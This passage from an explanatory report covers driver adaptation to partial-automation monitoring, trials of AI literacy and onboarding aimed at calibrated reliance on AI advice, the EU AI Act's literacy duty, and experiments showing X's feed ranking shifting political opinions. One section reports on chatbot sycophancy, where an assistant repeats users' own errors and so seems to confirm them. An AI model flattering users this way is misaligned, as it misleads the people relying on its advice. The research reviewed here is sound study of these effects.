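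In the Volvo data, Groups A and C were also distracted significantly more often in the second half of the month when driving unaided, so habits formed with Pilot Assist could have spread to ordinary driving. But I think this is weak evidence, because these drivers were also getting used to a borrowed car with cameras in it, and Group B showed no such increase.

Owners' views on safety features point the other way. Most of those who had received attention reminders in the 2022 survey said the reminders were helpful and made them feel safer, though some found them annoying. Once the researchers explained the purpose of lockouts, most respondents agreed that these would make them feel safer too. Approving of a safety feature in a survey is easy, however. A driver quoted in the title of *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, a study based on interviews with 103 users of partial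 automation, also admits, "I use it too liberally". That driver still has a standard of careful driving and knows they are not meeting it.

### Letting the driver steer

Drivers' habits also depend on what happens when they steer while the system is on. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane. Tesla's Autopilot and Super Cruise stop steering, and the driver has to switch Autopilot back on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners of cars with these systems. The owners watched videos from the driver's seat of a car like their own, with partial automation on, and said what they would do.

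In one video, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer whose wheels touched the lane line. Owners whose systems allowed shared steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. When the trailer weaved in and out of its lane in another video, they were 48% less likely to say so. On a clear road, the two groups gave similar answers.

Most owners thought their system allowed shared steering, including many whose system did not. But their answers about the trailer varied with how the system actually worked. Mueller, who led the study, suggested that a system that switches off whenever the driver steers may discourage people from stepping in, because turning it back on is a nuisance. If she is right, drivers can learn from the consequences of their actions without forming a correct belief about the car, much as they learned to nudge the wheel.

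The owners' stated intentions may not match their behavior. They had also chosen their cars, so other differences between the brands' customers could explain part of the gap. Permission to drive hands-free probably doesn't explain it, since each side of the comparison included one system that allowed it and one that didn't. Shared steering also has an advantage over a warning, because it makes it easier for drivers to take part in the driving, while a warning requires drivers to show that they are paying attention.

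### Cameras and quick glances

Many newer systems use a camera to monitor the driver's face or eyes. These should be harder to get around by resting a knee on the wheel, and gaze direction is better evidence of attention than force on the wheel. But drivers can learn to get around a camera too. In MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), Pnina Gershon, who worked on both field studies, describes "check behaviors," in which a driver may look at the road just long enough to avoid an alert without properly returning to driving. She gives no figures for how often this happens, so it is not yet clear whether cameras have reduced the problem or mostly changed its form.

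Two fatal crashes show that camera monitoring can fail even without such a trick. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a March 2026 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise in hands-free mode struck stationary vehicles at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia. NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes and called for monitoring that detects distraction better. According to CNN (2026), neither the driver nor the system braked or steered away in either crash, and the monitoring failed to detect glances away from the road.

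The San Antonio driver was looking for navigation information on the car's screen. Gershon points out that such screens mix driving information with everything else, so it is hard to tell whether a glance at one is related to driving. The Philadelphia driver was intoxicated and using a phone, so that crash is poor evidence about gradual adaptation. Ford's system was not unusually lax for the industry. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that none of 14 systems met every requirement for monitoring the driver. Ford's came very close but failed to detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else.

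Tesla had added camera monitoring to Autopilot by 2021, but complaints about inattentive drivers have continued. In September 2026, a House Democrat urged the US auto safety agency to act on misuse of Autopilot and Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026).

Mueller and colleagues suggest that warnings could start sooner, escalate faster and take account of what the driver has done earlier in the trip. A driver who had already needed ten reminders in half an hour would get less time to respond to the eleventh. This would make waiting for the light and nudging the wheel less rewarding, although the team says the idea still needs testing. Drivers would presumably learn the new timing too.

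## Teaching users when to rely on AI

The drivers in the Autopilot study had an hour and a half of instruction before their month began, and they still learned to nudge the wheel while looking elsewhere. Every driver was instructed, so the study can't show whether the instruction helped. Researchers have tested teaching more directly on people who take advice from chatbots and image classifiers. These people can reject individual pieces of advice, so the aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

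### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) defines over-reliance as adopting an incorrect recommendation and under-reliance as rejecting a correct one. Suppose an AI system answers 80 of 100 cases correctly. A user works through them, takes a course, and then works through another 100 cases of the same kind.

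| The user's decisions | Before the course | After the course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts a right answer | 78 | 76 |
| Rejects a right answer (under-reliance) | 2 | 4 |
| Accepts a wrong answer (over-reliance) | 17 | 8 |
| Rejects a wrong answer | 3 | 12 |

In the example, over-reliance fell by more than half, while under-reliance doubled from a very low level. The user made 12 mistakes about when to rely on the AI, down from 19. The user also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just becoming more suspicious. Acceptances fell from 95 to 84, and nine of the 11 additional rejected answers were wrong. If the user had rejected 11 more answers at random, only about two would have been wrong.

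Rejecting a wrong answer from the AI doesn't always improve the user's final answer, because the user may replace it with another wrong one. After the course, the number of correct final answers falls from 78 to 76 if the user can't solve any of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and rises from 81 to 88 if the user can solve all of them. The course raises that number if the user can solve more than about two in nine of these cases. The two kinds of mistake may also differ in how much harm they do. If rejecting a right answer means missing a tumour, two more of those mistakes could do more harm than avoiding nine of the other kind prevents.

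Knowing that the AI is right 80% of the time would not have helped this user much, because the figure doesn't show which 20 answers to reject. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the related point that benchmark scores may mean little to everyday users, and suggests reporting how a model can be expected to behave.

### Teaching people where a model fails

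Onboarding is meant to give people this information before they start work. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had crowd workers solve selected examples with an AI's help and work out from them when to trust it. Workers who drew the right lessons did better afterwards. But when the researchers used a simulated AI whose weaknesses they knew, only half of the participants could describe those weaknesses accurately.

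Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used written rules to teach people when to rely on an AI. They first recorded how people performed alone and when they chose to use the AI's answer. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by using the AI more or by ignoring it. A language model described each group in plain language by comparing cases inside it with cases outside. People studied the resulting rules before starting the task.

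The main task was to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time, and people alone 78.5%. With the AI's help, people scored 77.2% without onboarding and 82.6% with it. The gain was only just statistically significant, with 50 participants in each group judging 20 images each. People who had onboarding used the AI's answer more often, in 25.5% of cases compared with 16.5%, which suggests that under-reliance had been part of the problem. They were also about two seconds faster per image.

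The same method made no difference when people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. They scored 75.0% without onboarding and 74.4% with it. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's explanations often included statements of uncertainty, which may already have told people when to be careful. People working without GPT-3.5 scored only 52.8%. As in the invented example, people gain little from knowing that an answer may be wrong if they can't find a better one.

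*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why this kind of teaching had failed with language models. The researchers found that the models do have failure patterns that people could learn, but that automatic methods need to get better at discovering them. In their user study, teaching the patterns helped people anticipate when a model was likely to err, but it did not make the person and the model more accurate together. They propose that how well people anticipate errors is the better measure of teaching. It is a fair measure of what people learned, but people who have to act on the answers will care more about combined accuracy.

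### Trials of AI literacy teaching

Onboarding usually covers one model and one task. AI literacy courses are broader and teach how systems such as ChatGPT work, where they go wrong and how to use them well. Puppart and Aru tested a very short course on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The students solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Nineteen students, chosen at random, first spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

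Students who read the full text adopted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right recommendations, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a significant difference. Overall, they made the right decision 57.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the control group. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the text seems to have made students more suspicious of recommendations in general rather than better at judging them.

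Telling people to be sceptical can have much the same result. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* summarises two experiments in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and made it worse as the experiment went on. Calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to harm it. (Warnings have also failed to protect writers from biased suggestions.)

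Redesigning how AI advice is presented has a similar limitation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested interfaces that broke the AI's advice into parts. The interface affected how often people followed the advice but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad. People overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, likewise found that several interventions reduced appropriate reliance or at best left it unchanged.

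The most encouraging trial, reported in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 practice with a chatbot in a two-hour workshop. The pupils learned why chatbots produce wrong or incomplete answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they and a control group that had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

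Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, while the control group accepted 66.7%. The workshop pupils accepted good prompts almost as often as the control group did, so they had not just become more suspicious of all prompts. After accepting an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the control group. Their final scores were modestly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 versus 10.3.

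There are several reasons for caution. Classes attended according to the school's timetable, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test. If those were weaker pupils, the workshop will look more effective than it was. Accepting a poor prompt is also a different mistake from accepting a wrong answer, so the study measured over-reliance only indirectly. Two days is a short time, and the Estonian students went straight from the text to the puzzles, so neither trial shows whether the effects of teaching last through weeks of ordinary use, the period over which the Autopilot drivers grew less attentive around warnings.

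Knowing more about AI doesn't reliably change how people use it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, they reported higher AI literacy than a control group, but trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. In the French study, pupils' ratings of how well they understood ChatGPT and how much they trusted it did not predict how they behaved with it.

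*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested another intervention, which taught people about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with their users. Participants ranked items for a survival scenario, consulted an assistant and then gave a final ranking. The teaching had no significant effect on the accuracy of the final rankings. The assistant's advice was worse when it repeated more of the user's initial errors. This makes sycophancy hard to catch, because users who check the advice against their own view find that the two agree, which looks like confirmation.

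AI errors can still mislead people even after much longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme and could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those given error-free suggestions. All the physicians had taken the programme, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

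In most everyday use, people get no feedback on whether an AI's answer was right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or a rash, for example, may never find out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to an assistant's reliability when the experimenters showed them the correct answers, but not when they weren't shown them. A course can provide the correct answers, but afterwards people have to rely on what they remember, and the model may have changed since.

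### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, employers have a legal duty to support AI literacy. Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026). It originally required organisations that provide AI systems, or use them at work, to take steps to ensure their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The EU later considered a November 2025 proposal to drop the mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

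The final amendment kept the duty but weakened it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the change came into force on 27 July 2026 and calls the new duty an "obligation of means", meaning a duty to make an effort rather than achieve a result. National market surveillance authorities enforce it, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*.

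The lawmakers justified the change by saying that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones. The trials provide another reason, since nobody has yet shown how to guarantee calibrated reliance. But an employer could satisfy the new wording with a course that has no effect on how staff use AI. Article 4 does not require anyone to check whether staff accept fewer wrong answers from AI after training. It does direct the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the Act, to recommend common objectives, and these could include such checks.

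The article also leaves out most ordinary users. A hospital must support AI literacy among the doctors who use its diagnostic system, but the duty does not extend to a patient who consults a chatbot at home.

### Boosting people's awareness of their own thinking

Calibrated reliance is about accepting or rejecting individual answers, but Lopez-Lopez and colleagues focus more on the effects of many conversations. They argue that drift could occur even if the answers were accurate. A person who keeps getting fluent, agreeable replies may ask a narrower range of questions and become more confident without learning anything new. Counting right and wrong acceptances would not reveal these changes.

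Boosting, their remedy, is meant to strengthen metacognition, people's ability to monitor and control their own thinking. They suggest simple rules for four moments:

- Before using a chatbot for something that matters, the user decides what role it should have, such as tool, adviser or brainstorming partner.
- During the conversation, the user treats a sudden feeling of confidence as a cue to ask for a counterargument, or for the same content in another style.
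- Over days or weeks, the user looks back for signs that their questions have become narrower.
- Before acting, the user makes an independent check in proportion to the stakes, and delays a serious decision.

A nudge could have the same aim. For example, a company could display the AI's uncertainty by default to get people to check more. This takes little effort from users, but it works only in that company's product and only until the company changes the display. A boost teaches people a rule that they can use with any chatbot. It also depends less on the cooperation of AI companies. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues note that these companies' commercial incentives often diverge from the public interest. But users have to remember the rule and make the effort to apply it.

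Some evidence suggests that people judge their own knowledge and performance poorly when they use AI. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People admitted not knowing the answer 3% of the time with the model available, compared with 44% without it. Paying them raised the 3% figure only to 8%. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes another study, in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than others did. That is a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that ordinary AI literacy courses will fix the problem.

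These findings support the case for boosting but also show a weakness in it. A rule that starts with noticing one's own overconfidence is of little use to someone who doesn't notice it. Rules triggered by outward events, such as a weekly review or a decision with real consequences, look more promising. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have yet to test any of them, and say researchers should look for interventions whose effects don't fade with repeated use.

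### Facts about a tool and standards for using it

Much AI training teaches both facts about a tool, such as "chatbots sometimes invent sources," and standards for the user, such as "check every source before citing it." *Beyond the Black Box*, a 30-minute workshop for hospital residents, covers the limitations and biases of AI recommendations and teaches residents to decide how much scrutiny a recommendation needs based on the clinical risk. The boosting rule about checking in proportion to the stakes is also a standard.

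Training can teach a value judgment even when it appears purely factual, because trainees who learn the level of caution their teacher considers right also adopt the teacher's view of which mistakes matter. For example, calling the hypothetical course a success means judging that nine fewer wrong acceptances are worth two more wrong rejections. A hospital and a marketing agency might reasonably disagree about that.

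Teaching users when to rely on AI does not have to change their values. A doctor who cares about patients and learns to check risky AI advice is pursuing the same aim in a better way. But training might change what people count as good work, which tasks they respect and whom they blame for errors, without anyone having argued for these changes.

People could come to think that good work is whatever AI does well. Training might encourage this by concentrating on tasks with clear answers, which make reliance easy to measure. Puppart and Aru chose their puzzles partly for this reason. In the French study, Clerc and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the pupils' final answers, after confirming on a sample that it agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. There is no sign that this distorted the results, but if schools routinely marked work this way, pupils would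 have a reason to learn which answers the model scores highly.

The nearest thing to direct evidence is a survey, *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026). Students who relied more on language models reported more benefit to their originality, and this link was slightly stronger among students with higher AI literacy. The evidence is weak because the difference explained less than 1% of the variation in students' answers, and the survey did not test whether literacy had changed anyone's idea of originality. The more literate students may have used the models better.

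Onboarding might also lead people to place less value on tasks that AI does badly, though this is more speculative. It teaches people when to use the AI and when not to, and in a workplace that rewards speed, they might start to see the cases they must handle without it as a nuisance. It is just as plausible that they would value those tasks more, since employers may pay most for work that AI can't do. None of the trials described here measured how much participants valued different tasks. Researchers could test this by asking people to divide time or money among tasks before and after onboarding, and comparing their choices with those of people who had no training.

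Training could move blame to the user. Once a company has taught its staff that a system makes mistakes, an employee who accepts one seems to have had fair warning. Brooks expected pedestrians to get similar treatment, and in the 1920s car makers used accident statistics to blame them. Article 4 does not settle who is responsible for a wrong decision, but an employer could point to the course it provided and blame the employee. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that AI systems raise liability problems. But the training trials did not measure blame, so this shift is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by describing the same error to two groups, telling only one that the user had been trained, and asking both who was at fault.

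There is better evidence on whether such blame would be fair. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Years of practice helped the very experienced readers far more than a short course on AI is likely to, but wrong advice still often misled them. The organisations that build and deploy such systems can foresee these errors at least as well as users can, so giving users a training course is a poor reason to excuse those organisations.

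## Turning a social media feed's ranking on and off

Social media users usually aren't told when software decides which posts they see. Several large field experiments have tested how this ranking affects people's opinions and habits. The most informative one took place in 2023 on X, formerly Twitter. Switching ranking on moved some users' political opinions to the right, while switching it off for other users had no detectable effect.

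### Ranking as a nudge

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. In a ranked feed, software scores each post by predicting how the person will respond to it, then puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video apps ranks videos. The system narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates. For each candidate, it predicts how long the user would watch and whether they would like or share it, then combines these predictions into a score using weights that reflect the company's business goals. It sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone.

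In 2023, X offered both kinds of feed. The "Following" tab was chronological. The "For you" tab reordered posts and added some from accounts that the user didn't follow.

Ranking is a nudge, because users can still scroll down or change tabs. It works partly through position. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders in a simulated Reddit feed. Posts lower down got about 40% less engagement, but participants rarely mentioned rank as a reason for their choices. In this short test, rank didn't affect how relevant, trustworthy or good they thought the posts were.

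The default matters too. Before the 2023 experiment, 76% of participants used X's ranked feed, which was the default. Some no doubt preferred it, but many people never change a default. Users did notice when Twitter overrode their setting in January 2023 by making "For you" the default tab. The change was very unpopular, and Twitter then let people return to whichever tab they had last used, according to Fortune (2023).

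### The experiment on X

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Nature, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. X had no part in the study. In July 2023 they randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

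The design amounts to two experiments, because people started on different feeds. Of those who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed, and about half of them switched to the ranked one. The other 3,759 had been using the ranked feed, and about half switched to the chronological one. The researchers compared each group of switchers only with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

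| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Agreement with Republican policy priorities (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Thought the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
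| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning on the feed's ranking raised agreement with Republican policy priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 points. It raised the share of people who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points, and hostility to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4. (Rounding explains small mismatches with the table.) An index of all the questions about policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 55th percentile. That is a small change for one person but could matter across millions of users.

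Switching ranking off had no detectable effect on these opinions. This part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other, so a reverse effect of the same size would very likely have been detected.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or the level of hostility between parties (affective polarisation), which researchers measure by asking how warmly people feel towards each side. When the team split the sample by party, Republicans and independents accounted for the shift in opinions, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. But the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

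Of the participants, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the figure was 89% among those whose browsers the team could check. People who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out, but the team's checks suggest that this doesn't explain the results. The researchers paid participants $2.50 for keeping to the feed and returning for the second survey. Even this small payment gave people a reason to stay on a feed they had previously avoided. Without it, someone who disliked the ranked feed might have left within a day. The experiment therefore shows what ranking can do to such people, but it is weaker evidence of how often ranking has that effect in ordinary life.

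The direction of the shift may also be specific to X in the summer of 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that ranking for engagement could amplify other political views in other countries or on other platforms. The tilt probably began before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016.

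### Why switching off had no effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in which accounts people followed. Their explanation has three steps, and they collected some evidence for each.

Ranking changes which accounts people see. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would get on each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Political activists' share of posts was 27.3% in the ranked feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organisations' share was 11.3% in the ranked feed and 26.7% in the chronological one. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, as expected from a system that selects for engagement.

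Users then follow some of the accounts they have seen. People who switched ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal accounts or news outlets.

People then keep these follows, which also shape their chronological feeds. After seven weeks, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking than in those of people who never had, a difference of 9 percentage points. There had been no such difference before the experiment.

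Someone who has used the ranked feed for years has probably been through all three steps. When they turn ranking off, they stop getting new suggestions but keep the accounts they followed because of earlier ones. This is a case of path dependence, in which an early experience or choice makes later choices of the same kind more likely. In simulations from *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), turning ranking off spread users' attention more evenly over the accounts they already followed. But the model allows no other effect, because without ranking its users can see only accounts whose posts they have shared before.

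The table offers a little more support. People who switched to the ranked feed ended up with almost the same opinions as those who had been on it all along. For example, 40.9% of those who switched expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment, compared with 41.0% of those already on it. This could mean that most of the effect happens within a few weeks and then levels off. But people had chosen their original feeds, and the match could be partly a coincidence.

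The link from follows to opinions is the weakest part of the explanation. The researchers never switched ranking on and then off again for the same people, so they didn't observe whether anyone's new opinions lasted after the return to a chronological feed. Fewer than half the participants let them see whom they followed. Among those who did, switching ranking on increased the share following any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points, which is smaller than the change in views of Zelensky. Much of the shift in opinion during the seven weeks may have come directly from the posts that ranking added, and follows may have preserved only part of it. People can also keep believing something after its source disappears from their feed.

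The ranking's political slant doesn't fully explain whom participants followed either. Ranking raised liberal activists' share of the feed by about as many percentage points as conservative activists' share, yet only the conservatives gained followers. Perhaps participants already followed most of the liberal activists they liked, or conservative activists were better at winning over people who were open to them.

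Another explanation for the asymmetry may be that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who use a ranked one. They were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Reweighting the data to even out such differences barely changed the results, but it can't adjust for unmeasured traits. For example, a strong wish for control could lead people to choose the chronological feed and also make them respond differently to a ranked one.

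### The earlier result on Facebook and Instagram

An earlier experiment had suggested that ranking has little effect on people's politics. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranked feeds to chronological ones during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation.

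The Facebook experiment tested only the effect of turning ranking off. The X experiment also found no effect from turning it off, so the two studies agree on the change they both tested. If Facebook's ranking had already influenced whom people followed and what they thought, switching them to a chronological feed in 2020 would have been too late to show it.

That makes an earlier effect on Facebook possible, but it isn't evidence that there was one. To find out, researchers would have to switch ranking on for people who had been using Facebook without it, and few such people were left by 2020. The platforms also differ in their owners and content, and the two studies took place at different times. Polarisation on X stayed the same whether ranking was switched on or off, so the explanation based on follows may not be needed for polarisation. The X study did find effects on opinions about current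 events, which are probably easier to change than polarisation.

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit the explanation based on follows fairly well, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation lowered reported support for Trump, though the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave Facebook also do other things with their time, so these studies can't isolate the effect of the follows.

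### Re-ranking hostile posts

X's own ranking changes many things at once, adding entertainment as well as posts by activists. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only people's exposure to hostile political posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in 2025. The researchers used a language model to score political posts on X for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Before the intervention, about a tenth of the posts that participants saw were hostile by this definition.

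The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 participants who had agreed to install a browser extension. For the first three days, the extension did not change anyone's feed. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

People who saw fewer hostile posts became warmer towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more became cooler by 2.5. The data are compatible with a warming of anything from almost nothing to about 4 degrees, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anger and sadness also changed while people used the feed, though not in the survey afterwards. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension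 affecting their experience. Chenyan Jia, who helped lead the study, told Northeastern University that the team removed no posts, partly to avoid concerns about censorship.

So ranking can affect hostility between parties, even though X's ordinary ranking had no detectable effect on it in 2023. The two results are compatible because pushing down nearly all hostile posts is a more targeted change than replacing one ordinary feed with another. But the re-ranking study followed people for only a week of changed feeds, so it can't show whether the warmer feelings lasted.

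In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test around the 2024 US election. For six months, a browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings to people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. Some promoted posts with qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and another added news from reliable outlets. The analysis covered 9,386 people, including a control group with normal feeds.

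Taken together, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. People became warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The change in the gap was no larger than the effect of a week's re-ranking in the earlier study, so the extra months don't seem to have added much, though the interventions were too different to compare exactly. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably weakened the effect. Support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news didn't change significantly.

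Users with the calmer feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The decline was clearest with the rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. Both replaced some of what people would otherwise have seen with posts from accounts they didn't follow. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose by about as much. A company could therefore adopt such a ranking with little harm to its business. It would then be choosing how its users should feel about their political opponents, and most of them might never notice.

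### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Ranking can alter habits as well as political attitudes. The clearest recent evidence comes from a bedtime campaign on a Chinese video app, studied by Luo and colleagues. In spring 2022, the app had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For one week, it ranked these videos slightly higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

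During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group. Their total use rose by 2.2%. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

The team argues that the change lasted because of how the recommender responded. The system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched. When they watched the reminders, it treated those views as evidence of their tastes and began recommending more entertainment. Over the next eight weeks, games' share of recommendations was almost 4% larger than in the control group, while the share for books and reading was about 2% smaller. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most, a pattern that a simple novelty effect would be unlikely to produce.

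This is a very large effect for one clip of under 30 seconds, especially since only 18% of the first group received a reminder. The team considers the possibility that the clips advertised celebrity content and also changed users' own tastes, but it favors the explanation that the system uncovered existing demand. Even so, some people who watch more videos at three in the morning might, on reflection, have preferred to sleep.

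In both the video app and X, a brief change in ranking continued to have effects after people's feeds went back to normal. On X, the effects continued through the list of followed accounts, which users can inspect and edit. In the video app, they continued through the system's estimate of each user's tastes. People are much less likely to know that this estimate has changed, and a few ordinary evenings of scrolling may do nothing to correct it.

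### Opinions, follows and political identity

The X experiment changed people's attitudes to Trump's prosecution and the war in Ukraine, and which policy issues they prioritized. New priorities don't necessarily reflect new values, since someone who sees more posts about crime may prioritize it because they now believe it is getting worse. The researchers didn't measure values in the broad sense, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them changed.

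There was no sign of a change in political identity. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), from Roland Hodler's university, the University of St. Gallen, suggests that identities may take much longer to change than opinions about current issues. Seven weeks is too short to test this. New and long-term users of the ranked feed held similar opinions, which is slight evidence against a slow build-up, but those opinions were about current issues and don't show whether identity changes.

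The survey can't show whether any of this was drift. It recorded the same change whether a participant had found an activist's argument convincing or had seen the same complaint every day until it sounded familiar. Even a participant convinced by an argument was choosing from accounts that a system had selected to hold their attention, which raises the separate question of whether such a system gains from changing its users.

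X has changed its feeds since 2023, so the experiment's figures no longer describe what its users get. Grok, the company's AI system, now ranks the "Following" tab as well, although a chronological version remains available, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X*. Social Media Today reports that neither tab is chronological when users log in. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 X also began giving more prominence to replies from people a user already follows. That could make accounts that users followed long ago matter more. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, users who want to undo the effects of ranking will have to review the accounts they follow as well as change the setting.

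## Writing with suggestions that favour one side

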